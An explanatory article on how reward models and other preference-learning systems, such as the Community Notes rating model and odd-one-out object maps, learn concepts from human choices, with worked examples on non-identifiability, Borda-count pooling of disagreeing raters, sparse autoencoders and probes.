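# Concepts inside models trained on human choices: values, rater habits or demographics

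## How a model learns from choices, and what counts as a concept inside it

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns from records of people's choices rather than from correct answers. Its best-known product is the reward model, a program that gives each chatbot response a single score, which is higher for responses that people would be more likely to choose. Developers then train the chatbot to write responses that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Other systems also use people's choices or ratings. Community Notes, the fact-checking scheme on the social network X, uses volunteers' ratings to decide which notes to display. Psychologists map the similarity between objects by repeatedly asking people which of three is the odd one out.

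These models don't come with a description of what they have learned, so researchers have begun to look inside them for concepts, meaning recognisable properties such as length, politeness or political leaning. Finding a concept doesn't settle what it represents. A reward model that favours bullet points may have picked up something people care about, a habit of the people paid to compare responses, or the taste of one social group, or it may have kept a leaning that the underlying language model already had. The difference matters in practice. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that RLHF pushes a chatbot towards text that maximises the reward model's score, whatever the reason for that score.

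### One preference pair

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why a houseplant's leaves are turning yellow, and the chatbot drafts two responses. One is a bulleted list that names overwatering as the likely cause. The other is a paragraph of general encouragement that names no cause. A rater, a person whose choices or ratings serve as data, reads both and picks the list. The data keep only a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one.

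The rater may have recorded more than a choice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes interfaces where raters mark how much better one response is on a five-point or eight-point scale. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a binary signal before training. A chosen response can also be incorrect, because when both responses are wrong, the rater chooses the less wrong one.

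Training needs a link between the scores a model gives and the choices people make. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952:

P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = score of chosen − score of rejected

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 about 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to every score changes no probability, and a reward of 4.2 is meaningful only relative to another score. Training minimizes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of this probability. The loss is 0.69 when the gap is 0 and 0.31 when the gap is 1.

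Suppose a reward model records only whether a response has bullet points and whether it names the cause, each as a 1 or a 0. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Both weights start at 0. In one pair, the rater chose a response with both properties over a response with neither. Because the weights are 0, both responses score 0. The gap between the scores is therefore 0, and the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.5.

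Training reduces the loss by changing each weight in proportion to the shortfall in the predicted probability (1 minus 0.5) multiplied by the difference between the two responses on that property (1 for both properties). With a step size of 1, both weights rise to 0.5. The chosen response then scores 1, the rejected one still scores 0, and the predicted probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.73.

The rater may have picked the list only because it named the cause, and may have liked it better as a paragraph. The label records only which response won, not why, so the update gives some credit to every property that differs between the two responses. Given two new responses that both miss the cause, one bulleted and one plain, the model now predicts a 62% chance that the bulleted one wins.

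More pairs can correct the mistake. Suppose the next pair compares a plain paragraph that names the cause with a bulleted list that does not, and the rater picks the paragraph. Both responses score 0.5 under the current weights, so the gap is again 0, and the same rule moves the weight on bullets back to 0 and the weight on the cause up to 1. This works because each response in the pair had only one of the two properties. If helpful responses in the data nearly always have bullets, the pairs provide very little information about which property people wanted.

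A real reward model follows the same logic on a larger scale. According to Lambert, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small linear layer that outputs one number. The language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, or vector. The standard recipe uses only the output at the final token and discards the rest, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) sets out; "value" in that title is the reinforcement-learning term for expected future reward and has nothing to do with morals. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, writes the calculation as

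reward = w · h + b

where h is the final vector, w is a fixed list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. In one widely used reward model with eight billion parameters, h has 4,096 entries.

The constant b cancels in every comparison. As in the toy model, the weights w move towards whatever separates the chosen response's vector from the rejected one's. But training normally adjusts the underlying language model too, so the vectors also shift. Unlike the toy model's entries, the 4,096 entries have no labels such as "has bullets" or "names the cause", so finding concepts takes special tools.

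### What else the model receives

A concept inside a model trained on choices is evidence about those choices only to the extent that it could not have come from another source. Models differ a great deal in how far other sources can be ruled out, and most fall into one of three cases.

In the simplest case, the model receives only who rated which item and what rating they gave. The core of Community Notes works this way. *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (Gamba, Ha and colleagues, 2026) gives its formula. The predicted rating is the sum of a general constant, a number for the rater (some people are generous), a number for the note, and the product of the rater's and the note's positions on a single axis. The product raises the prediction when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. X treats the note's own number, which is what remains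 after accounting for the agreement between positions, as the note's quality.

*Two Fault Lines* (2026) fits a relative of this model, with two axes, to the public Community Notes data of June 2026. The model receives only triples of note, rater and rating (0, 0.5 or 1), without the text of the notes. The axes are latent factors, which are coordinates the model assigns because they help to predict ratings, and they have no meaning set in advance. If an axis lines up with left and right, that is a finding about who agrees with whom, and researchers add the names "left" and "right" afterwards. Gamba and colleagues also prove that ratings alone cannot determine which position counts as neutral. Maps built from odd-one-out choices usually belong in this case too, because the model holds a list of numbers for each object and is not given the object itself.

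In a second arrangement, the model receives the items themselves but no labels or descriptions of them. Christiano and colleagues made this approach well known in 2017. *RENEW* (2026) describes how a person compares two short stretches of behaviour by an agent, such as a simulated robot, and the choice is recorded as 0, 1 or, for a tie, 0.5. A reward model then learns to score stretches of behaviour using the Bradley-Terry rule. Because it takes the behaviour as input, it can score a stretch that nobody has rated, whereas the Community Notes formula cannot score a note without ratings. The set-up supplies no words, so any concept the model forms has to come from regularities in the behaviour and from the choices.

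The remaining case is the reward model behind a chatbot. It starts as a base model, a language model already trained on a vast amount of human writing, and learns from preference pairs only at the end. In 2025, Christian and colleagues studied ten reward models, nine of them from the top twenty of a public leaderboard. All ten began as versions of Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama.

Most reward models are built on pretrained language models, so few are trained only on choices. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used one preference dataset of about 77,000 pairs and another of about 850,000. The text used to pretrain a language model is larger by many orders of magnitude. A language model needs some grasp of politeness to predict text, so a politeness feature in a reward model built on one is little evidence about the raters. The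 weight that the reward puts on politeness is more informative, though it too may partly reflect the base model.

The cases also differ in whether the model uses information about the rater. The Community Notes formula includes a term for each rater but does not use the note's text. A standard reward model is trained on text, with no record of who made each choice. Its loss takes the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response, and pools all raters' choices as though one person had made them. Testing whether a reward model has learned the taste of a particular group therefore requires information that was not in the model's training inputs.

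The choices are often not made by humans. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* describes the labels as coming from human raters "and/or a carefully prompted LLM" (large language model). UltraFeedback, which Lambert calls the first prominent synthetic preference dataset, uses AI ratings to pair the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly picked lower-rated one. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method gives a language model a principle from a written list and asks it which of two responses fits better. NVIDIA has trained models on a combination of human preference data and AI feedback. Some pairs need no judge, such as a correct and an incorrect solution to the same mathematics problem.

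The leading laboratories have not made public how much they rely on human and AI labels, and Lambert knows of no open model released, as of 2026, with both its complete human preference data and the methods used to collect them. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but have more of it. AI judges tend to prefer their own responses to those of other models, and a reward model trained on their judgments can learn this preference as readily as it would a human bias. How much the concepts in such a model reveal about what people value therefore depends on how well the AI judge imitates human raters.

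### Features, sparse autoencoders and probes

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify in different contexts, such as "a dog" or "words of praise". A feature is the concept's representation in the model, a direction or unit in its internal numbers that responds to one describable property of the input. In their definition, the feature must also have a causal effect, so that strengthening or suppressing it changes what the model does. They note that many of the features researchers extract may fail this second requirement, so it is important to know whether anyone has tested a reported feature by changing it.

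A direction is a fixed pattern across many of the 4,096 numbers. It tends to represent a concept more cleanly than a single number does, because single numbers often respond to several unrelated things at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for such patterns without being told what to look for. It learns a dictionary of directions, usually several times as many as the vector has entries, and rewrites each vector as a sum of just a few of them. Take a final vector with three entries:

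h = (1.2, 2.2, 0.8)

Suppose the dictionary holds five directions, among them (0.6, 0.8, 0), which responds to bulleted lists, and (0, 0.6, 0.8), which responds to apologies. Then

h = 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0.6, 0.8)

with the other three directions at zero. Three opaque numbers have become "bulleted list, strength 2; apology, strength 1".

The dictionary comes from training on a large collection of vectors, with one penalty for inaccurate reconstruction and another for using too much of the dictionary at once. A researcher or another AI system then reads the texts on which a direction is most active and proposes a description, so a name like "bulleted list" is a hypothesis. The dictionary can also differ from one training run to the next.

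The rewriting has an extra use in a reward model, because the score is a weighted sum of the same vector. Nadaf shows that multiplying a feature's direction by the reward weights w gives the contribution of one unit of that feature. Let w be (1, 0.5, −1) and b be 0. The list direction then earns 1 point per unit and the apology direction loses half a point, so this response scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, the same as w · h. Nadaf warns against reading this as "bullet points added 2 to the score", because a contribution in this accounting is a different quantity from the effect of actually removing something from the network, and their values can differ.

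A probe, by contrast, starts with a property the researcher has chosen. The researcher collects responses with and without that property and fits a simple classifier to their vectors. Suppose the fitted direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the probe classifies a response as having bullets when the dot product of this direction and the response's vector exceeds 1. For the vector above, the dot product is 0.72 + 1.76 = 2.48, so the probe correctly classifies the response as having bullets.

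Of that 2.48, 0.48 comes from the apology, because the two directions overlap. A response with a very strong apology (strength 3) and no list would score 1.44, and the probe would wrongly detect bullets. Real probes can make the same mistake by responding to something that merely accompanies the property. Even a well-fitted probe shows only that the property can be read from the vector, not that the model uses it. Finding out whether it does requires a causal test, in which the researcher changes an input, an activation (one of the model's internal numbers) or a training label and checks whether the output changes.

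### Four readings of one feature

Suppose a researcher finds a feature in a reward model that responds to bullet points and raises the score. There are four possible explanations, each with different predictions.

The feature may track a value, meaning a consideration that raters would endorse as a reason for their choice wherever it is relevant. Few people care about bullet points themselves, but many care about being able to follow instructions at a glance. If the feature tracks that value, raters asked to explain their choice should mention ease of reading and still endorse that reason when they see the pair again. Their preference for bullet points should be strong in instructions for assembling a bookcase and absent in a letter of condolence. It should also fade when a muddled list competes with a clear paragraph.

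A rater quirk is a pattern in raters' choices that comes from rating habits or from the task, and that raters would not endorse as a reason for choosing. The cleanest test for a layout quirk shows raters the same words with and without bullets. If they choose the bulleted version well over half the time, but say on reflection that the layout should not have counted, this is evidence of a quirk. The evidence is stronger if the effect is largest among raters who are working fast. Lambert lists formatting habits among the known biases of preference data, along with verbosity, flattery and undue weight on a response's opening words.

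The feature may instead be a demographic proxy, standing in for membership of a group, and it is essential to specify whose membership. If it is the rater's, one group would pick lists and another would not when both judge the same pairs. Two reward models, each trained on one group's choices, would then give bullets different weights. Testing this requires records of who chose what.

On the text's side, the group is the people a response is by or about. If the "bullet point" feature also responded to office prose without bullets, and the score moved when a researcher changed a response's dialect but not its layout, the feature would be registering a kind of writer. In a 2025 study, Christian and colleagues found a starker text-side pattern, in which reward models gave systematically low scores to words naming certain identity groups. They suggest this may be a side effect of training against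 harmful content.

Finally, the reward model may have inherited the preference from its base model. To test this, one can train two reward models from different base models on identical pairs with identical settings. If one favors bullets much more strongly than the other, the pairs cannot explain the difference. The 2026 study of inherited biases ran this experiment on words instead of layout, and differences between base models persisted after training.

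The researchers also compared how readily the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama (those already trained to follow requests) produce each possible token in reply to a question that asks for a one-word answer. The token that Gemma favoured most strongly relative to Llama was the double asterisk that opens bold type in Markdown. This suggests that a leaning towards visible formatting can be in place before reward-model training begins. An inherited leaning may still reflect human choices, though, because instruction-tuned models may have been through preference training of their own.

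These explanations can all be true at once. The base model may supply the ability to detect a list, hurried raters may first push the reward model towards rewarding lists, and a real liking for readable instructions may account for the rest of the reward. It therefore helps to ask separately where a feature came from and where its weight in the score came from. In a chatbot's reward model, the feature for bullet points very probably came from the base model, which had to handle lists to predict text, and the dispute is mostly about where its weight came from.

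## What choices can and cannot determine

Even an unlimited number of choices would not settle every dispute about where a weight came from, because two different accounts of what raters want can predict exactly the same choices. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. It is easiest to see in the kind of model behind Community Notes, which has only a few parts. Chatbot reward models have a related problem because they pool many people's choices into one score.

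### Splitting a rating into quality and leaning

Without the terms for the general level of ratings and each rater's generosity, which make no difference here, the Community Notes formula is

rating = q + u × v

where q is the note's quality, u is the rater's leaning and v is the note's leaning. The signs of the leanings have no political meaning. As Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out, multiplying every u and every v by −1 leaves each product unchanged, so a positive number could stand for either camp.

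A less obvious change also leaves the ratings alone. Subtract the same number k from every rater's leaning, and add k × v to every note's quality. The new rating is

(q + k × v) + (u − k) × v
= q + k × v + u × v − k × v = q + u × v

which is the old rating. Gamba and colleagues illustrate this with two notes and three raters. Note A has quality 0.8 and leaning −1, Note B has quality 0.6 and leaning +1, and the raters sit at −0.5, 0 and 2.

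| Rater's leaning | Leaning after a shift of 1 | Rating of Note A | Rating of Note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.2 | 2.6 |

The rater at 2, for example, gives Note A 0.8 + 2 × (−1) = −1.2. After a shift of 1, A's quality is −0.2 and B's is 1.6. The same rater, now at 1, gives Note A −0.2 + 1 × (−1), which is still −1.2. All six ratings stay the same, but B has gone from slightly worse than A to much better.

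This can happen because "quality" in this model means the rating that someone with a leaning of 0 would give. Before the shift, that person is the middle rater. After it, the zero point lies between the middle rater and the one on the far side, and no rater in the example has that leaning. Choosing the zero point therefore means choosing whose opinion counts as quality. In this example, any shift above 0.1 puts B ahead.

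Ratings can still show who tends to agree with whom, and which of two equally left-leaning notes is better. A shift doesn't change the relative distances between raters, and it adds the same amount to any two notes with the same leaning, so their order stays the same. A note with a leaning near 0 barely moves. But ratings can't show whether a good left-leaning note is better than a mediocre right-leaning one.

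No algorithm can solve this problem from the ratings alone. Gamba and colleagues prove that for any two notes with different leanings, some shift reverses their order without changing any rating. A method that receives only the ratings must give the same answer before and after the shift, so it is wrong in one of the two cases. It can choose an order by assuming, for example, that the average rater is neutral, but the ratings don't support that assumption over another.

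### Where the fitting procedure puts neutral

The Community Notes algorithm still produces one quality number for each note because it uses regularisation, a penalty on large values that keeps the estimates stable when raters have rated few notes. The standard version, L2 regularisation, squares all the leanings and qualities, weights each kind and adds them up. Since the shifted solutions all fit the ratings equally well, the algorithm picks the one with the smallest penalty.

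The penalty on rater leanings pulls the zero point towards the average rater, because shifting a set of numbers makes their squares smallest when they average zero. The penalty on qualities pulls it back towards the original zero. A shift adds k × v to each quality, and if quality and leaning are uncorrelated, that can only spread the qualities out and make their squares larger. Gamba and colleagues prove that the result is a compromise:

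neutral point = s × average leaning of the raters, with s between 0 and 1

The fraction s approaches 0 as the ratio of the penalty on qualities to the penalty on rater leanings grows, and approaches 1 as that ratio shrinks. At s = 1, notes would rank by their average rating, and quality would mean whatever pleases the average rater. In the example, the raters' average leaning is 0.5. With equal penalties, the neutral point is about 0.26, which gives A a quality of 0.54 and B 0.86. B therefore ranks above A, although the example was built so that A is the better note.

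The theorem assumes that ratings follow the formula, that raters differ in leaning, that the notes' qualities and leanings each average zero and are uncorrelated, and that the overall penalty is very small. The lack of correlation matters most, because if better notes tend to lean one way, a heavy penalty on qualities moves the neutral point away from the true zero. The opposite setting still puts the neutral point at the average rater. The procedure is therefore more dependable for adding up preferences than for finding the truth.

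Gamba and colleagues checked the theorem on simulated ratings from 101 raters of 100 notes. When the raters' average leaning was 2, the formula predicted a neutral point of 0.80, and two ways of measuring it in the fitted model gave 0.72 and 0.78. With a balanced pool of raters, the ten notes that the model ranked highest had almost as much true quality as the best ten. With an average leaning of 2 in either direction, they had 21% less. The researchers did not test real ratings, where nobody knows a note's true quality, and X adds filters and weights that the theory leaves out. It is therefore unknown how much this effect distorts the notes people see.

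Regularisation also makes raters' positions harder to interpret. Goyal and colleagues note that it pulls a new rater's estimated leaning towards zero until enough ratings accumulate. A rater near zero may therefore be a centrist or someone about whom the model has little information.

### Axes that turn

A model with two latent factors raises a further problem. Suppose raters disagree both about politics and about how strictly a note should cite its sources. Each rater and each note then has two coordinates, and the rating is

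q + u₁ × v₁ + u₂ × v₂

If we plot all the raters and notes on a sheet of paper, turning the sheet around its centre doesn't change the sum of the two products, because the sum depends only on how far the rater and the note are from the centre and on the angle between them. For example, a rater at (2, 1) and a note at (1, 3) have products that add up to 2 + 3 = 5. Turning the sheet 45 degrees moves the rater to about (0.71, 2.12) and the note to about (−1.41, 2.83), and their products still add up to −1 + 6 = 5.

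If the axes originally stood for politics and strictness, rotating them makes each new axis a mixture of the two. The model fits the choices exactly as well at any angle. The shift problem also applies to each axis separately.

Goyal and colleagues list rotation among the ambiguities that regularisation resolves. That can't be right for two axes with the same L2 penalty, because rotating the points around the origin doesn't change their distances from it, and so doesn't change the penalty. The axes the model learns therefore depend on arbitrary details such as the starting values. With one axis, only the sign is ambiguous in this way. Goyal and colleagues defend using one axis, partly because a single dimension explains over 83% of the variation in roll-call votes in the US Congress.

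A researcher can choose between angles by adding an assumption, for instance that each item should have large values on only a few axes. The axes then depend partly on the assumption as well as on the raters. Gamba and colleagues compare their result to a 2019 proof by Locatello and colleagues that separating underlying factors is impossible without such built-in assumptions.

A researcher therefore needs evidence from outside the ratings to name an axis "politics". If some raters have said in a survey which party they support, the researcher can look for the direction on the sheet along which party support changes most. When the points are rotated, that direction rotates with them, so the finding doesn't depend on which axes the software produced.

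### Pooling raters who disagree

A standard reward model has no input that identifies the rater. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is not among the model's inputs. This includes the rater's identity, the instructions the rater received and any lapse of attention. The paper proves that when hidden context is present, ordinary preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the share of raters who would choose it over another response, averaged over all the other responses.

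Suppose raters compare three answers to the question about the yellowing houseplant. A is a single sentence, B is a bulleted list and C is a long essay. Sixty percent of the raters are in a hurry and rank them A, B, C. The other 40% want detail and rank them B, C, A.

60% of raters prefer A, the single sentence, to B, the list, and 60% prefer A to C, so A's Borda count is 60%. Only 40% prefer B to A, but every rater prefers B to C, so B's count is (40% + 100%) / 2 = 70%. C's count is 20%. The list has the highest count, although most raters prefer the single sentence to either of the others.

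A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices gives C a score of 0, A about 1.24 and B about 1.55. Its predictions do not match the raters:

| Comparison | Share of raters | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The table also shows why the theorem holds. Training ends when no small change to any score would reduce the loss. At that point, each response's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual ones. For A, 42 + 78 equals 60 + 60. Raising a response's score raises all its predicted win rates, so a response with a higher actual total must end up with a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can give any response any score, and pairs drawn uniformly at random from all possible pairs.

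Developers rarely have pairs like that, and the mix of pairs they do have affects the scores that training produces. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the data encode a win rate for each pair of responses to a prompt. When no set of scores can reproduce those rates, training finds the closest approximation, giving more weight to the pairs that occur more often.

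In the houseplant example, this means that the share of essays can decide whether the single sentence or the list scores higher. Against a single sentence or a list, the single sentence wins 10 percentage points more often than the list does (counting a match between identical responses as a coin toss). Against an essay, it wins 40 points less often. These differences balance when essays make up a fifth of the sampled responses. If the chatbot that supplies the responses writes fewer essays than that, the single sentence gets the top score, even though the raters' preferences are the same.

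In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues examined how often this could happen with real opinions. They estimated how strongly different groups favoured each answer to 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, then calculated Borda rankings for different mixes of alternatives. Changing the mix changed the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136. In half the cases where the ranking changed, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from some answers to others was enough. These are calculations from estimated preferences, not results from trained reward models, but they suggest that the problem isn't confined to invented examples.

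Hidden context can come from the instructions raters are given as well as from differences between raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged half the pairs of responses by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. A model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful response above the safe one for 52.4% of jailbreaks, compared with 3.7% for a model trained on the harmlessness half and 25.1% for one trained on both. The combined model's leniency therefore reflects an average of two sets of instructions rather than the raters' attitude to harm.

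### Strength of feeling, and the meaning of a split

A single choice shows which response a rater prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less often, which benefits most users slightly but deprives a minority of information they badly need.

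If the company could average how much each response is worth to each student, the response that mentions the grant might rank first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average worth from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. One person's repeated choices can indicate how strongly they prefer a response, because people choose less consistently when two responses are worth nearly the same to them, but pooling different people's choices removes this information. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to raters who are inconsistent in this way.

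When hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the learned ranking generally matches the ranking by average worth. The two rankings can differ when raters disagree much more about some responses than about others. Shirali and colleagues give the example of three equally large groups of people who read summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average worth but the highest Borda count, because they narrowly win against either alternative, in about 50.3% of comparisons. A feature for medium length could therefore earn a positive weight even though no group strongly prefers medium summaries.

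A 50–50 split between two responses can arise in several ways. Every rater may be choosing at random, half may firmly prefer each response, or all may find the two equally good and pick one because the form requires it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices, however many are collected, can't distinguish these cases. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a related argument by Chidambaram and colleagues, who call for richer feedback than two-way choices when groups of raters differ in ways the data do not record.

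Asking raters the same question twice helps separate lasting disagreement from random choice. If raters split evenly into two firm camps, two different people disagree half the time, but each person gives the same answer both times. If everyone chooses at random, one person's two answers differ as often as two people's answers do. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between these two rates measures how much of the disagreement is lasting. A "can't choose" button is still needed to tell random choices from ties. Their proof treats a rater's two answers as independent, so a rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it will look more decided than they are. Their experiments use only synthetic data.

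Siththaranjan and colleagues look for hidden context without collecting new choices. Their model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one, and they calculate what proportion of the variation in scores the text explains. In one version of the method, the proportion was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. A low proportion is a sign that something besides the text is affecting the choices, but it doesn't identify the cause, since inconsistency also counts as hidden context.

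### Reading a feature as a value

A positive weight on a feature in a pooled reward model shows that responses with that feature tended to win against the alternatives on offer, but it does not show that most raters wanted the feature, or that anyone wanted it very much. For example, a researcher might find that a feature for bulleted lists raises the score in the houseplant reward model, even though only 40% of raters put the list first. The list's lead over the single sentence also depends on how many essays were in the data.

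The pairs provide no information about some weights. Adding a constant to every score changes no comparison, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A feature that responds to the topic of the prompt and is equally active for both responses cancels out of every pair. Something other than the pairs, such as the starting values, must then determine its weight.

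A perfect fit does not guarantee that the choices reflect a value, either. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly when the winning and losing responses to a prompt come independently from two separate pools, as they can when developers take the winners from a strong chatbot and the losers from a weak one. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in the winning pool to its frequency in the losing pool. Suppose the strong chatbot uses bullets in 60% of its responses and the weak one in 20%, and the responses are otherwise alike. A response with bullets then scores log(0.6/0.2), or 1.10, and one without scores log(0.4/0.8), or −0.69. The model scores bulleted responses much higher even though no rater expressed a preference for them.

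More data can resolve some of these ambiguities. Shirali and colleagues show that pairs of choices linked to the same rater, even an unnamed one, are enough to estimate how much raters differ over a given comparison. This is impossible when the choices aren't linked. If every type of rater labels every pair, a model can learn the average of their preferences.

In a test with three types of simulated rater, who liked long, short or medium-length text, a reward model trained on pooled choices agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs. A model trained on labels that all three types agreed on reached 93.9%. Pooling lowered agreement only modestly here, but real raters differ over much more than length.

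Knowing who made each choice is less useful if different people judge different material. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and prefer more technical answers. They tested this problem on the same helpfulness and harmlessness data, adding synthetic labels so that each kind of prompt also had judgments by the other standard. They told their models which standard applied to each pair. When each standard appeared only with its own kind of prompt in training, all three designs scored below 55% on the unfamiliar combinations, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy improved when the training data mixed prompts and standards.

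An outside anchor can fix the neutral point in a factor model. Gamba and colleagues suggest using notes that experts have already judged, or direct signs of quality such as whether a note cites sources. In their two-note example, one trusted fact, that A is better than B by 0.2, would rule out every shift except zero. Using experts' judgments makes the experts' point of view the neutral one, so someone still has to choose a viewpoint, but the choice is explicit.

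Varied items help separate properties that usually occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took responses with separate scores for truthfulness and for following instructions, and generated choices from a fixed rule that gave following instructions three times the weight of truthfulness. They trained reward models on text with different degrees of correlation between the two properties, and tested them on text where the correlation was negative. Accuracy on this test was 64.5% after training with no correlation and 57.8% after training with a correlation of 0.9. On new text that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test would have missed most of the problem. In the full dataset the correlation is 0.63.

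Pairs with the same words in both layouts test whether raters prefer the bullet points themselves. Showing raters those pairs twice would still not separate a value from a habit, because a rater who always picks the bulleted version out of habit will choose as consistently as one who finds lists easier to follow. Telling the two apart requires the raters' reasons, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting along with their choices.

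## Concepts recovered from choices without labels or descriptions

Despite these limits, researchers have recovered recognisable concepts from choices alone in a map of everyday objects, the Community Notes model and a model of how similar faces look. None of these systems is built on a language model or received words describing the items, so any structure in them must come from the raters, the selection of items or the assumptions of the fitting procedure. People named the concepts afterwards, and the evidence for those names varies a good deal.

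### A map of objects from odd-one-out choices

THINGS is a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. In *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) showed online raters three of the photographs at a time, without captions, and asked them to pick the object least like the other two. Because the raters were judging similarity, their choices can show which properties they notice and use, but not what they like.

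Picking the odd one out of three objects amounts to picking the most similar pair, and the third object affects which properties count. A tomato goes with milk when the third object is a table, because both are food. If the third object is wine, milk may go with the wine instead, because both are drinks.

The method, called Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE), gives each object a list of numbers, none of them below zero. The similarity S of two objects is the dot product of their lists. The probability that a rater keeps objects i and j together and rejects k is

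P(i and j stay together) = e^S(i,j) / (e^S(i,j) + e^S(i,k) + e^S(j,k))

This extends the Bradley-Terry rule from two options to three, with the similarities of pairs in place of the scores of responses.

Suppose the map has only two dimensions, which happen to match food and redness. A tomato is at (2, 1), milk at (1.5, 0) and a fire engine at (0, 2). The tomato and the milk have a similarity of 3, the tomato and the fire engine 2, and the milk and the fire engine 0. The formula gives a 71% chance that the rater rejects the fire engine, 26% for the milk and 4% for the tomato. If a hammer at (0, 0) replaces the fire engine, the chance that the rater rejects the hammer is 91%.

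The numbers start out random. Training adjusts them to make the raters' choices more probable, while a penalty proportional to the sum of all the numbers pushes them towards zero. Most end up at or near zero. In the 2019 map, the typical object had nonzero values on 14 of 49 dimensions.

The penalty and the ban on negative numbers make the dimensions readable because they help to determine the rotation, which the choices leave open. If we rotate the map by 45 degrees, an object that is purely food moves from (3, 0) to (2.12, 2.12), and the sum of its numbers rises from 3 to 4.24. A purely red object moves from (0, 3) to (−2.12, 2.12), which the ban rules out. The procedure therefore favours axes on which most objects score zero. This assumes that people think of each object as having a few properties to some degree and lacking the rest.

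The penalty also influences how many dimensions remain. If two objects both score 1 on each of two near-identical dimensions, those dimensions add 2 to their similarity. A single dimension on which both score 1.41 adds the same amount, but the penalty is 1.41 per object instead of 2, so the procedure tends to merge the two dimensions. Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions and kept 49.

In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) enlarged the data from about 1.5 million choices to 4.7 million, made by 12,340 raters. That is still less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets. The new map has 66 dimensions. Some came from splitting older dimensions, such as one that had combined "plant-related" with "green".

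### Naming the dimensions

At this stage a dimension is only a column of 1,854 numbers. One of the researchers, Martin Hebart, inspected all 66 dimensions and named each one. He had also named the 49 dimensions of the earlier map, and his names mostly agreed with those that participants gave. *Mental representations of objects reflect the ways in which we interact with them* (2020) lists some of the labels people chose, including categories such as "animate" and "building", uses such as "can tie" and "can contain", and physical properties such as "made of metal".

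People can find a theme in almost any group of pictures, so agreement on a name is fairly weak evidence. Zheng and colleagues ran a stricter check by trying to predict each of the 49 dimensions from 5,929 properties that other people had listed for objects in an unrelated project. Across the 496 objects that appeared in both datasets, the median correlation between a dimension and its prediction was 0.58. The most useful properties were those of animals for one dimension, and "made of metal", "made of wood" or "is red" for others.

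Zheng and colleagues also tested whether typical members of a category lie closer to its centre on the map, as they should if a dimension measures how strongly an object belongs to the category. They found a significant correlation with people's typicality ratings in five of nine categories, including weapons (0.69) and vehicles (0.67). For animals the correlation was −0.14.

### Predicting new choices

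The 66-dimension map correctly predicts 64.1% of choices held out from training, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When many raters judged the same triplets, the most popular answer accounted for about 68% of choices on average, which is the most that a model could predict if it ignores who is choosing. In the 2019 tests, SPoSE predicted 63.7% of choices, while lists of numbers derived from word patterns in text predicted 49% at best. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the choices contain visual information, such as whether something is pink or flat, that is less prominent in writing.

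Individual raters are more predictable than the group. When Hebart and colleagues repeated a triplet after 16 to 20 others, raters gave the same answer 86% of the time, though the true figure is probably lower because some may have remembered their first answer. Saravanan and colleagues recommend comparing individuals with the group to separate lasting disagreement from random choice. The gap between 68% for the group and 86% for individuals suggests that raters differ in lasting ways, which the map averages over.

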